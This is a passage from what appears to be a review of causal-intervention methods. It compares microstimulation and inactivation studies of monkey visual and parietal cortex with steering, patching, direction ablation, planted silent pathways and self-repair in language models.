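| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Steering changes the output for both B activations to "A". For the first, the change comes entirely through the third hidden unit, which is silent on all four natural activations. An ordinary steering vector can therefore activate a silent pathway even if nobody searched for such a pathway.

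Grant and colleagues conclude that the vector changes the answer only by switching on the silent unit, but this is true only of the first B activation. With the second, the hidden units take exactly the values they have for the first A, so every later layer would respond as it does to a natural input. The two steered activations are equally far (0.87) from the nearest natural one, so in this example distance from natural activations can't show whether the vector worked through the silent unit or the usual route.

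As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the answer is still "A". In the example it isn't, and they take this as confirmation that the silent unit caused the effect. But the second B activation also fails the check, even though the silent unit played no part there. In both cases the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, which the network scores as 0. Steering can therefore fail the check even when it worked through the ordinary route.

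Switching on a silent unit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a strong enough signal from the context produces a third answer, C. With natural activations, the threshold for this signal is at least 1.25. After steering has switched on the silent unit, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tests the vector with a signal of 0.5 sees a clean change from B to A, but with a signal of 1 the same vector produces C.

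#### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for trained interventions, such as DAS. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the values it should produce. To the training objective, they then add a penalty that grows with the distance and angle between the altered activation and that average.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty made the altered activations more natural without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions this training found also worked better on classes left out of training.

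Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence doesn't rule out silent pathways. In the toy network, for example, a push shorter than the natural difference was enough to activate one.

### Planting silent pathways in language models

Researchers need cases where the answer is already known to test which measurements can detect a silent pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding silent pathways to GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B.

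The models did two simple tasks. They chose a verb to agree with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and they chose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream to make the models give the other answer.

Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · h̃ − b)

where h̃ is the normalised input to the MLP in a later layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u · h̃ on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. (Other kinds of text might still activate it.) An intervention that pushes h̃ past the threshold switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the answer one way or the other.

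Liu and Chen inserted 24 units at a time. The units sent their output either directly towards the answer, into one existing neuron, across 64 existing neurons, or across 128 neurons with each held within its natural range. In the last version, only the combination of the neurons' values is unnatural.

The researchers tested over 1.4 million interventions, including full patches, difference-of-means pushes and several forms of DAS. The difference-of-means pushes had coefficients of up to 5, where 1 adds the difference between the two class averages. The researchers then ran the model again for each intervention with the planted units turned off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-route success if it had produced the intended answer with those units on but failed to with them off.

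#### Distance from natural activations

Liu and Chen compared possible warning signs using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a warning sign gives a random wrong-route success a higher score than a random success that doesn't depend on the planted units. A perfect warning sign has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

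On the pronoun task, an altered activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbours was a poor warning sign of a wrong-route success. Two versions of this measure had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. At 0.21, the wrong-route success was closer to natural activations in about 79% of pairs.

Reversing the measure wouldn't solve the problem, because its AUROC on the agreement task in the Pythia models was between 0.47 and 0.62. Two other, more elaborate measures sometimes did better but were inconsistent, and one ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

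Liu and Chen's explanation is that a planted unit lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. If so, the low scores partly reflect how strong they made the units. A weaker unit might need a larger change, which could make successes that use the wrong route look less natural.

The two distance measures were more informative when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked instead where the planted units supplied most of the evidence for the answer, scoring 0.53 to 0.80 on the pronoun task. Distance therefore gives some indication that an intervention has activated unusual units, but among successful interventions it doesn't reliably show that the answer depended on those units.

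#### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the later layers. They record the range of each MLP neuron's values in natural runs that give the same answer as the altered run. They then repeat the altered run with every later neuron held within its range, and compute

dependence = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

The margin is the log-odds of the model's answer over the alternative. Dependence is the drop in margin when unusual neuron values are corrected, divided by a typical natural margin, with negative results counted as zero. If the margin falls from 6 to 1 and a typical natural margin is 4, the dependence is 1.25, so the unusual values contributed more than a typical natural margin. A harmless addition leaves the later neurons unchanged, so it scores zero. A second version of the test first moves each layer's activation towards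 similar natural ones, which can also correct unnatural combinations of neurons.

| Planted units | Distance to nearest natural activations | Clamping | Clamping after moving towards natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in single neurons | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In range, GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| In range, GPT-2, agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| In range, both Pythia models | 0.25–0.54 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.73–0.85 |
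| In range, Qwen, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| In range, Qwen, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

(All values are AUROCs for wrong-route successes.)

The results in the first row are impressive but partly circular. When the planted units are new neurons that never fire on natural prompts, clamping holds them at zero. This is nearly the same as turning them off, which is how one checks whether the success was genuine. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a check that the method works at all. The in-range cases test the method properly, and their results depend heavily on the model and the task.

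The high scores are also less stable than they appear in the table. They are averages over separate set-ups, and when Liu and Chen pooled the successes instead, the scores for the visible units in GPT-2 on the pronoun task were only 0.68 to 0.77. Repeating one set-up on a different graphics processor lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-route successes from 246 to 66.

#### How often interventions use the planted units

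The planted units also allow a test of Makelov's concern about searching for directions. Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted units visible in single neurons. On the pronoun task, those units supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the kind of unit. DAS had therefore found the planted shortcut more often than the model's own mechanism.

On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was below 10% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. The strength of the ordinary route therefore affects how easily a search finds a silent pathway.

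In a test more directly relevant to steering, Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, so the search could not have aimed at the planted units. They then planted the units and scaled the intervention by a factor between 0.2 and 4. On the pronoun task in the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes still drew most of their margin from planted units. A direction found without any silent pathway present can thus activate one when the intervention is too large. Liu and Chen don't give the corresponding share for difference-of-means interventions.

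For GPT-2, they also trained DAS with a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers. Without the penalty, nearly all pronoun successes relied mainly on visible planted units. With it, under 5% did, and the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they also barred the search from using the directions that carried the genuine signal. The success rate dropped, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted units.

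#### Models without planted units

Planted units show that silent pathways can mislead, but they don't show how common naturally occurring ones are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models and treated a success as suspect if its dependence was above 1.

At most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any combination of model and task for full patches, difference-of-means pushes and ordinary DAS, and at most 0.2% for difference-of-means pushes alone.

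Liu and Chen then reran DAS, excluding the direction it had found before and the site's main directions of natural variation. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. Liu and Chen suggest that the genuine signal extends over more directions than they excluded. If so, success in an unexpected direction need not indicate a silent pathway, which supports the doubts in the 2024 reply to Makelov.

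Qwen was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes were suspect when one main direction was barred, and 47 of 155 were suspect when four were barred. All the suspect successes occurred at the last token, in layer 20 of 28, and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because later layers can react to the clamping itself and distort the measurement.

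The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of silent pathway, the kind that pushes single neurons out of range. In models with planted units, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when the units were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. A rate of 0.8% is therefore compatible with many wrong-route successes in which every neuron stays in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a silent pathway that runs through the attention step or an earlier position.

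Liu and Chen also used fairly weak steering. Their coefficients went no higher than 5, far below the multiples of the natural change that function vectors needed in the natural-size test. The two units are not identical, but stronger steering may well produce a higher rate of suspect successes.

### Teaching a system to follow an artificial signal

Silent pathways exist before the experiment starts. An experimenter can also train an animal or a model to respond to an artificial signal that previously had little influence on the trained behaviour.

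Maunsell and his colleagues trained monkeys to detect an electric current in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* (Cone, Ni and colleagues, 2018) describes the task. A monkey looks at the centre of a screen during two consecutive quarter-second intervals, each marked by a tone. A faint spot appears in one of them. The monkey then looks up if the spot came in the first interval or down if it came in the second, and earns juice for a correct answer. Once it does this well, the experimenters replace the spot with the current, which the monkey has to detect with nothing relevant on the screen.

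Cicmil and Krug review two earlier studies of how well monkeys detect microstimulation of visual cortex. Murphey and Maunsell found that, after training, monkeys could detect small currents in all five visual areas they tested. The threshold increased gradually across areas, from about 6 microamperes in V1 to 11 in inferotemporal cortex. Reaching such low thresholds took thousands of trials. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites the other study, in which Ni and Maunsell found that the threshold in visual cortex fell from about 50 to 5 microamperes over a few thousand trials.

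Training also changed how well the monkeys saw. After they learned to detect currents of 6 to 10 microamperes at a site in V1, they needed stronger visual stimuli to notice anything in the part of the visual field that the site serves. Retraining them with visual stimuli restored their vision there, but their thresholds for the current rose again. Cicmil and Krug take the recovery as evidence that reversible changes in connections between neurons, not electrode damage, caused the loss.

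In the original MT experiments, the monkeys gained nothing by following the current. In the detection task, only the current indicates the correct answer, so the reward teaches the monkey to use it.

#### Models trained to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, ran a comparable experiment on seven language models. They built steering vectors for 500 concepts by taking the activation for a prompt about each concept and subtracting the average activation for neutral household words. They added these vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model, at the last token of the prompt, and fine-tuned the model to say whether a concept had been injected and, if so, which one. The training data also included runs with no vector or a random vector, for which the correct answer was that no concept had been injected.

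The test used 121 new concepts. Before training, the models reported an injection in 0% to 8% of steered runs. After training, the rate ranged from 43% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B. No model reported an injection in the unsteered test runs. The models also named the right concept in 29% to 78% of cases.

The trained models learned to detect a fairly specific set of vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of vectors built by other methods when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% when the cosine was below 0.3. It also rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length, so it had not simply learned to respond to any unusual activation.

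Fonseca Rivera and Africa then traced how an added vector changes the activations in later layers of the trained Gemma model. The changes caused by different concepts turned towards a shared direction, and their cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 at the layer where the researchers added the vector to about 0.75 at the last layer. A linear formula predicted the final change from the added vector almost as well in the untrained model as in the trained one. However, the change predicted for the untrained model did not make the trained model report an injection. They conclude that training redirected a transformation that already existed. The untrained model carried information about the vector to its last layer, but did not use it to report steering.

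As in the monkeys, training affected ordinary performance. Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%, although the Qwen models' scores fell less. Reducing the strength of the fine-tuning by a tenth raised Gemma's score to 33% without reducing detection.

#### Why success after training is weak evidence

Training would probably teach a monkey to report a current in an area whether or not that area normally contributes to what the monkey sees, so the report is weak evidence that it does. As a made-up example, suppose that monkeys learn to detect a current in 95% of areas that contribute to visual judgements and in 90% of areas that don't. Learning the task then multiplies the odds that the area contributes by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Murphey and Maunsell succeeded in every area they tested, which suggests that the two rates may be close.

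The same reasoning applies to a language model. If fine-tuning can teach it to report steering vectors for hundreds of concepts, a successful report shows that later layers can learn to read those vectors, but not that the model used the same directions to report anything before training. The losses in vision and mathematics show that training also changed the system whose earlier computation was in question.

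Behaviour at the very start of training is more informative, because reward has not yet taught the system what the artificial signal means. In Cone's experiments, some monkeys that had learned only to detect a spot of light reported currents in V1 immediately, and all did so reliably within a few days. This suggests that the current's effect is similar enough to that of a faint light for the monkeys to apply what they already know. Evidence from human patients supports this interpretation, since stimulating V1 usually makes them see a small spot of light. Areas beyond V1 need much more training, so success there is weaker evidence of how the monkey used them before.

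The low detection rates in untrained language models show only that the models rarely reported a vector, and a vector can change an answer without being reported. In a separate test on factual questions, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the untrained models towards a particular wrong answer, and the models gave it in 14% to 33% of trials. After learning to report steering, the same models gave the wrong answer more often, in 29% to 46% of trials.

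## When stimulation works but removal or another task disagrees

An added signal can change behaviour through a route that the system doesn't normally use. Researchers therefore also silence cells and check whether behaviour gets worse. If a monkey's judgement normally depends on a group of cells, silencing them should impair it. Stimulation and silencing often give conflicting results, and it can take years to find out whether the silenced cells were unnecessary or the rest of the brain compensated for their loss.

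### Area MT, where the evidence agrees

Newsome and Paré (1988) used a toxin to destroy a small patch of neurons in MT. According to Newsome and colleagues, the monkey's motion threshold the next day was three to eight times its earlier level, depending on the speed of the dots, but only in the half of the visual field opposite the lesion. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stripes in that half as well as before, so the lesion had not simply made it inattentive or blind there. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

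The first monkey, whose lesion covered only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex, recovered within a week with daily practice. In another monkey, the experimenters destroyed all of MT on one side, and its thresholds were permanently raised, though by less than in the first week. Pathways outside MT can evidently compensate for some of the loss, but not all of it.

A lesion can't show what MT contributes. MT might only provide a steady drive that keeps another area working, while that other area carries the direction signals that matter. The stimulation results make this unlikely, because the current biased monkeys towards whichever direction the local cells preferred, and a steady drive carries no information about direction. The lesion results make it unlikely that stimulation worked only through a normally silent pathway, since losing MT's ordinary activity harmed the same judgement. MT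 could still normally provide a steady drive and also happen to have a silent pathway for direction signals, but the data can be explained without that coincidence.

Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, came closer to the opposite of stimulation. They used a virus to make MT neurons light-sensitive, then used a weak laser to silence a small cluster of similarly tuned neurons on a random half of trials. When the laser cut local firing by more than about 45%, it shifted choices away from the cluster's preferred direction by 2.1 percentage points of motion strength.

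Even here, the deficit was easy to miss because it weakened over each session, and the monkeys' behaviour was largely normal whenever the dots and the laser stayed on for more than 350 milliseconds. If Fetsch's group had used only long displays, they might have concluded that these cells contribute little to judgements of motion.

### Area LIP, where it does not

Some neurons in area LIP, in the parietal cortex, fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. In the dot task, cells that represent one of the two answer lights fire faster as evidence for that answer builds up, and their firing rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. This rise looks like a running total of the evidence, but it could also occur if the neurons only received a copy of a total kept elsewhere.

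In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys. They placed one answer light where the cells at the site responded and kept the dots and the other light outside that region. As in the response-time experiment on MT, the monkeys answered whenever they were ready. The table gives each effect as equivalent evidence, in percentage points of motion strength.

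| Effect of the current | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the light the cells represent | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Faster choices of that light | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Slower choices of the other light | 7.7 | 1.6 |

When the monkeys only had to look at a single light, with no decision to make, the current changed their response times by less than 2 milliseconds, so the current seems to have affected the decision rather than the eye movement.

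For monkey B, the three numbers don't agree, so the current can't have acted just like extra motion. Hanks and colleagues explain this with a model in which evidence accumulates until the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. Stimulating MT adds to the evidence at every moment, and the additions pile up. Stimulating LIP adds a fixed amount to the total, once. If the bounds are at A and −A, and the current moves the starting point from 0 to z, then with no net motion

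P(choosing the light the cells represent) = (A + z) / 2A

The best fit for monkey B was an offset of 16.9% of the distance to the bound, which gives a probability of about 58%. A fixed offset like this changes response times more than choices, which matches the data.

The size of the offset is also plausible. LIP cells in this monkey fired at about 42 spikes per second at the start of a decision and 69 at the end, so 5 extra spikes per second would make up 18.5% of that increase. Hanks and colleagues took the 5 from their estimate for MT, and they call the exercise speculative.

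#### Silencing LIP

Ten years later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, silenced MT and LIP in the same two monkeys with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing for hours. They had first measured how well each area's activity predicted the monkeys' choices, using choice probability, which is the chance of correctly telling from a neuron's firing which of two trials with identical stimuli ended in a particular choice. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the area that better predicts choices also matters more for making them, silencing LIP should have impaired the monkeys' performance more than silencing MT.

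Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions, and performance recovered when the experimenters moved the dots out of the affected part of the visual field. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not significant, and caused no detectable bias. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval that ends at a reduction of roughly 9%, so silencing LIP may have a small effect, but not one as large as silencing MT.

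Katz and colleagues also had evidence that the drug worked. Electrodes confirmed that the cells had stopped firing, and silencing LIP changed the monkeys' choices in a separate task, where they could look at either of two remembered locations for a reward. They chose the location on the side opposite the silenced area 8.9% less often. Katz's group concluded that LIP isn't critical for the decisions in the main task and that its activity may reflect feedback from other areas or be a by-product of long training. They discounted the earlier stimulation result because a current in LIP can also excite the areas connected to it. Hanks and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem when they said they couldn't rule out that the current travelled backwards along incoming fibres.

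#### A deficit that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other parts of the brain had compensated for the loss of LIP. They silenced about 1.5 times the volume of cortex silenced in the earlier work and tracked the monkeys' behaviour trial by trial. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two lights had appeared first.

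In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the light on the opposite side less often than before. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500, although the cells remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Two of them still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the session, even though their performance on the trained task had recovered.

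An average over a whole session can hide such an effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero over 500 trials, it averages 10 points over those trials but only 5 over a session of 1,000. But Katz's group looked for changes within and across sessions and found none that suggested compensation, so averaging doesn't fully explain their result. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller inactivations left more healthy LIP cells nearby, which could have compensated faster. They also suggest that the highly visible moving elements in Katz's display gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time.

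Brain scans make compensation plausible. Klink and colleagues review two studies in which silencing LIP on one side increased activity in connected areas of both hemispheres. In one, the increase occurred when monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against it.

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Both groups found that silencing LIP makes monkeys choose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. Katz's group found this in free choices, and Jeurissen's found it in perceptual decisions as well. Neither found a consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. Jeurissen's group compares its effect to a change in the prior probability or value of one answer. The fixed offset in Hanks's model should produce the same kind of effect if its sign is reversed. Jeurissen's group argues that sensitivity could survive because the LIP in the other hemisphere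 represents the evidence for both answers. But Katz's group put both answer lights on the affected side in six further sessions, to make the monkeys depend on the silenced hemisphere, and still saw no clear impairment.

The evidence therefore supports a role for LIP in choosing where to look. It is not clear whether the brain adds up evidence about motion there. The stimulation result can't settle this, because giving one answer a head start would have the same effect whether the evidence is added up in LIP or elsewhere.

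#### Deficits can mislead too

Removal is not generally a more trustworthy test than stimulation. Jeurissen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that suddenly silencing one area can disturb healthy areas that depend on it, so a deficit need not mean that the silenced area does the job itself. Slonina and colleagues note that some researchers take recovery from a permanent lesion as a sign that the area had a permissive role. Slonina and colleagues think other circuits could also take over from an area that had an instructive role. They add that rewards may encourage this, because an animal that receives its usual feedback during inactivation can learn another way to solve the task.

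### The same cells in another task

Stimulation that affects one judgement may not affect another, even when the same cells have the information for both. Uka and DeAngelis (2006) compared two depth judgements in *Linking Neural Representation to Function in Stereoscopic Depth Perception*. In the coarse task, monkeys reported whether a noisy patch of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. In the fine task, they had to detect a slight difference in depth between the patch and its surroundings. Stimulating MT biased the coarse judgements but not the fine ones, although MT neurons were sensitive enough to support both.

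Training can change whether an area is needed for a task that the animal already knows. *Fine Discrimination Training Alters the Causal Contribution of Macaque Area MT to Depth Perception* (Chowdhury and DeAngelis, 2008) reports that silencing MT severely impaired performance in monkeys that had learned only the coarse task. After the monkeys had learned the fine task, silencing MT no longer impaired the coarse one, so a conclusion about MT's role would have depended on when the experiment was done. The depth tuning of MT neurons hadn't changed, so training probably changed which signals reached the decision.

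Area MSTd provides a similar contrast between two senses. An animal can judge its heading, the direction it is moving in, from the pattern of motion on its retina or from the vestibular organs of the inner ear, which sense acceleration. Many MSTd neurons respond to both kinds of signal. Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012), in *Causal links between dorsal medial superior temporal area neurons and multisensory heading*, stimulated and silenced the area while monkeys judged their heading. Both interventions strongly affected judgements based on vision.

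Reviews describe the vestibular results differently. *Temporal and spatial properties of vestibular signals for perception of self-motion* reports no significant effect, while *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* calls the effects weaker. Either way, the vestibular task could reveal a deficit, because silencing a different area, the parieto-insular vestibular cortex, significantly impaired performance on it.

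Here the results of stimulation and removal agree with each other but not with the recordings. The recordings clearly show vestibular signals in MSTd, but the monkeys' vestibular judgements depend on them little or not at all. The neighbouring area VIP also combines visual and vestibular signals, and according to *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans*, researchers still dispute whether it contributes to judgements of heading.

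### Removing a direction from a language model

In a model, a researcher can remove the signal along one direction and leave everything at right angles to it untouched. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, there are two common ways to do it:

set the component to zero: h ← h − (h · u)u

set it to its average μ: h ← h − (h · u − μ)u

Whether h · u is set to its average or to zero matters when the average is far from zero. Suppose h · u lies between 8 and 12 on ordinary text, with an average of 10. Setting it to 10 removes the differences between inputs and keeps the activation in its natural range along u. Setting it to 0 removes the same differences but also moves every activation far outside that range, so any damage to the output might come from the move rather than from losing the differences.

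A random direction is as weak a control for removal as it is for addition, because removing it barely changes the activations. A better control is another direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along u.

#### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text. When they swapped the component along this direction between a positive and a negative sentence, the model changed which sentiment it went on to express. They then removed the direction while a model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy.

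The 76% is a share of above-chance accuracy, and a model that guesses is right half of the time. A model with 90% accuracy is 40 points above chance, so losing 76% of those points would leave it at about 60%. The remaining 24% might come from other directions that carry sentiment, or from later layers that make up for the loss.

Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, nearly half of the full effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must gather information about the preceding words there and use it later. A general disturbance would not easily explain this result. A researcher who had only added a sentiment vector and seen the text become more cheerful would have had no reason to look for an effect at commas.

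#### Counting characters and planning rhymes

Two studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, combine removal with replacement in tasks where the signal's expected effect is clear. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model text with line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. They found a small set of directions that carry this count. Deleting these directions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model predicted a break.

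This combination is strong because the deletion harmed the one prediction that depends on the count, and the replacement used values that ordinary text produces. But the averages for successive counts lie along a curve that spans several dimensions, so adding a multiple of one fixed vector would be a poor way to change the signal.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line normally ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

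The signal was present before the behaviour, and the model rebuilt the whole line around the new ending, which a simple boost to the word "green" would not explain. The weak point is the strength of the interventions. Many suppressions in the same study set features to a negative multiple of their usual value, which pushes in the opposite direction and can change behaviour even if removing the signal would not.

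### Self-repair

Language models can also compensate for a removed signal. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When they disabled all of these heads at once, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

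McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect*. Researchers now call it self-repair. It helps to separate a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the log-odds of an answer, from the total effect of removing it:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect of removal

If a head adds 3 to the log-odds but removing it lowers them by only 1, later components make up the other 2. A researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that the head matters a third as much as it does.

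Some self-repair needs no backup component. The same normalisation that lets a large added vector reduce the prompt's influence also enlarges the rest of the residual stream when one part is removed. Suppose h consists of two parts at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Normalising h to length 1 gives the second part a length of 4/5. If the researcher removes the first part before normalisation, the second has length 1, an increase of 25%. When both parts favour the same answer, this increase offsets some of the effect of the removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute the repair of up to 30% of a head's direct effect to this rescaling. They also found that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

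So a null result from removal doesn't prove that the model or brain wasn't using what was removed. Jeurissen's monkeys took hundreds of trials to compensate, and they probably learned something in the process. A model, however, compensates within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. This resembles the compensation within 350 milliseconds that Fetsch's group saw in MT.

Repair within a single run is also easier to detect. The researcher can remove the signal while holding all later components at their values from the intact run, so that they cannot respond. If the answer then gets worse, the signal had a direct effect that self-repair was hiding. But this procedure misses any signal that acts by changing what later components compute, because it holds those components fixed. The researcher can also remove the suspected backups together with the signal.

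### Tests that together support normal use

Arguing that a signal is normally used to produce a behaviour requires four kinds of evidence. The signal should vary on natural inputs before the behaviour occurs. Removing it should weaken the behaviour, and restoring its natural value should bring the behaviour back. Adding the signal at a size that occurs naturally should induce the behaviour.

The small network from the discussion of silent pathways shows how these tests work together. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), its weights are (0, 2, 1), and its output is x. Removing a unit here means holding it at its average, 0.

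| Test | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removal changes the output | No | No | Yes |
| Restoring it alone rescues the output | No | No | Yes |
| Natural-size addition changes the output | No | No natural change to add | Yes |

Only the third unit passes every test. Recording alone would not distinguish it from the first, and stimulation alone would make the second unit, the silent pathway, look important.

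A rescue test should remove more than it restores. If a researcher removes a component and then puts the same value back in the same place, the original run is guaranteed to return. For the table, the test first sets all three hidden units to 0, which makes the output 0, and then restores one of them to its natural value. In a language model, the researcher could replace the emotional words in a review with neutral ones and then restore only the component along the sentiment direction. If the model again classifies the review correctly, that component carries enough of the lost information for the classification.

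Restoring the value from a different input is also useful because it distinguishes an instructive role from a permissive one. A signal that only kept the rest of the network working would restore the original answer whichever run it came from. For the third unit, the output flips instead, as in the earlier patching example.

A signal that the model normally uses can still fail some of these tests. A backup mechanism can hide the effect of removing it. Restoring or adding the signal may do nothing if the behaviour needs several signals at once, or if the researcher intervenes at a layer where the model hasn't computed the signal yet, which may be why Shih's one-layer patch failed. A failure is therefore a reason to look for a backup, or for other signals the behaviour needs, before concluding that the model doesn't use the signal.

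For area MT, recordings, lesions and stimulation at plausible strengths cover three of the four tests. The fourth, rescue, is much harder in a brain, because an electrode makes all the cells near its tip fire together and can't reproduce the spikes each would have fired. In a model, the researcher can record an activation's natural value and copy it back exactly.
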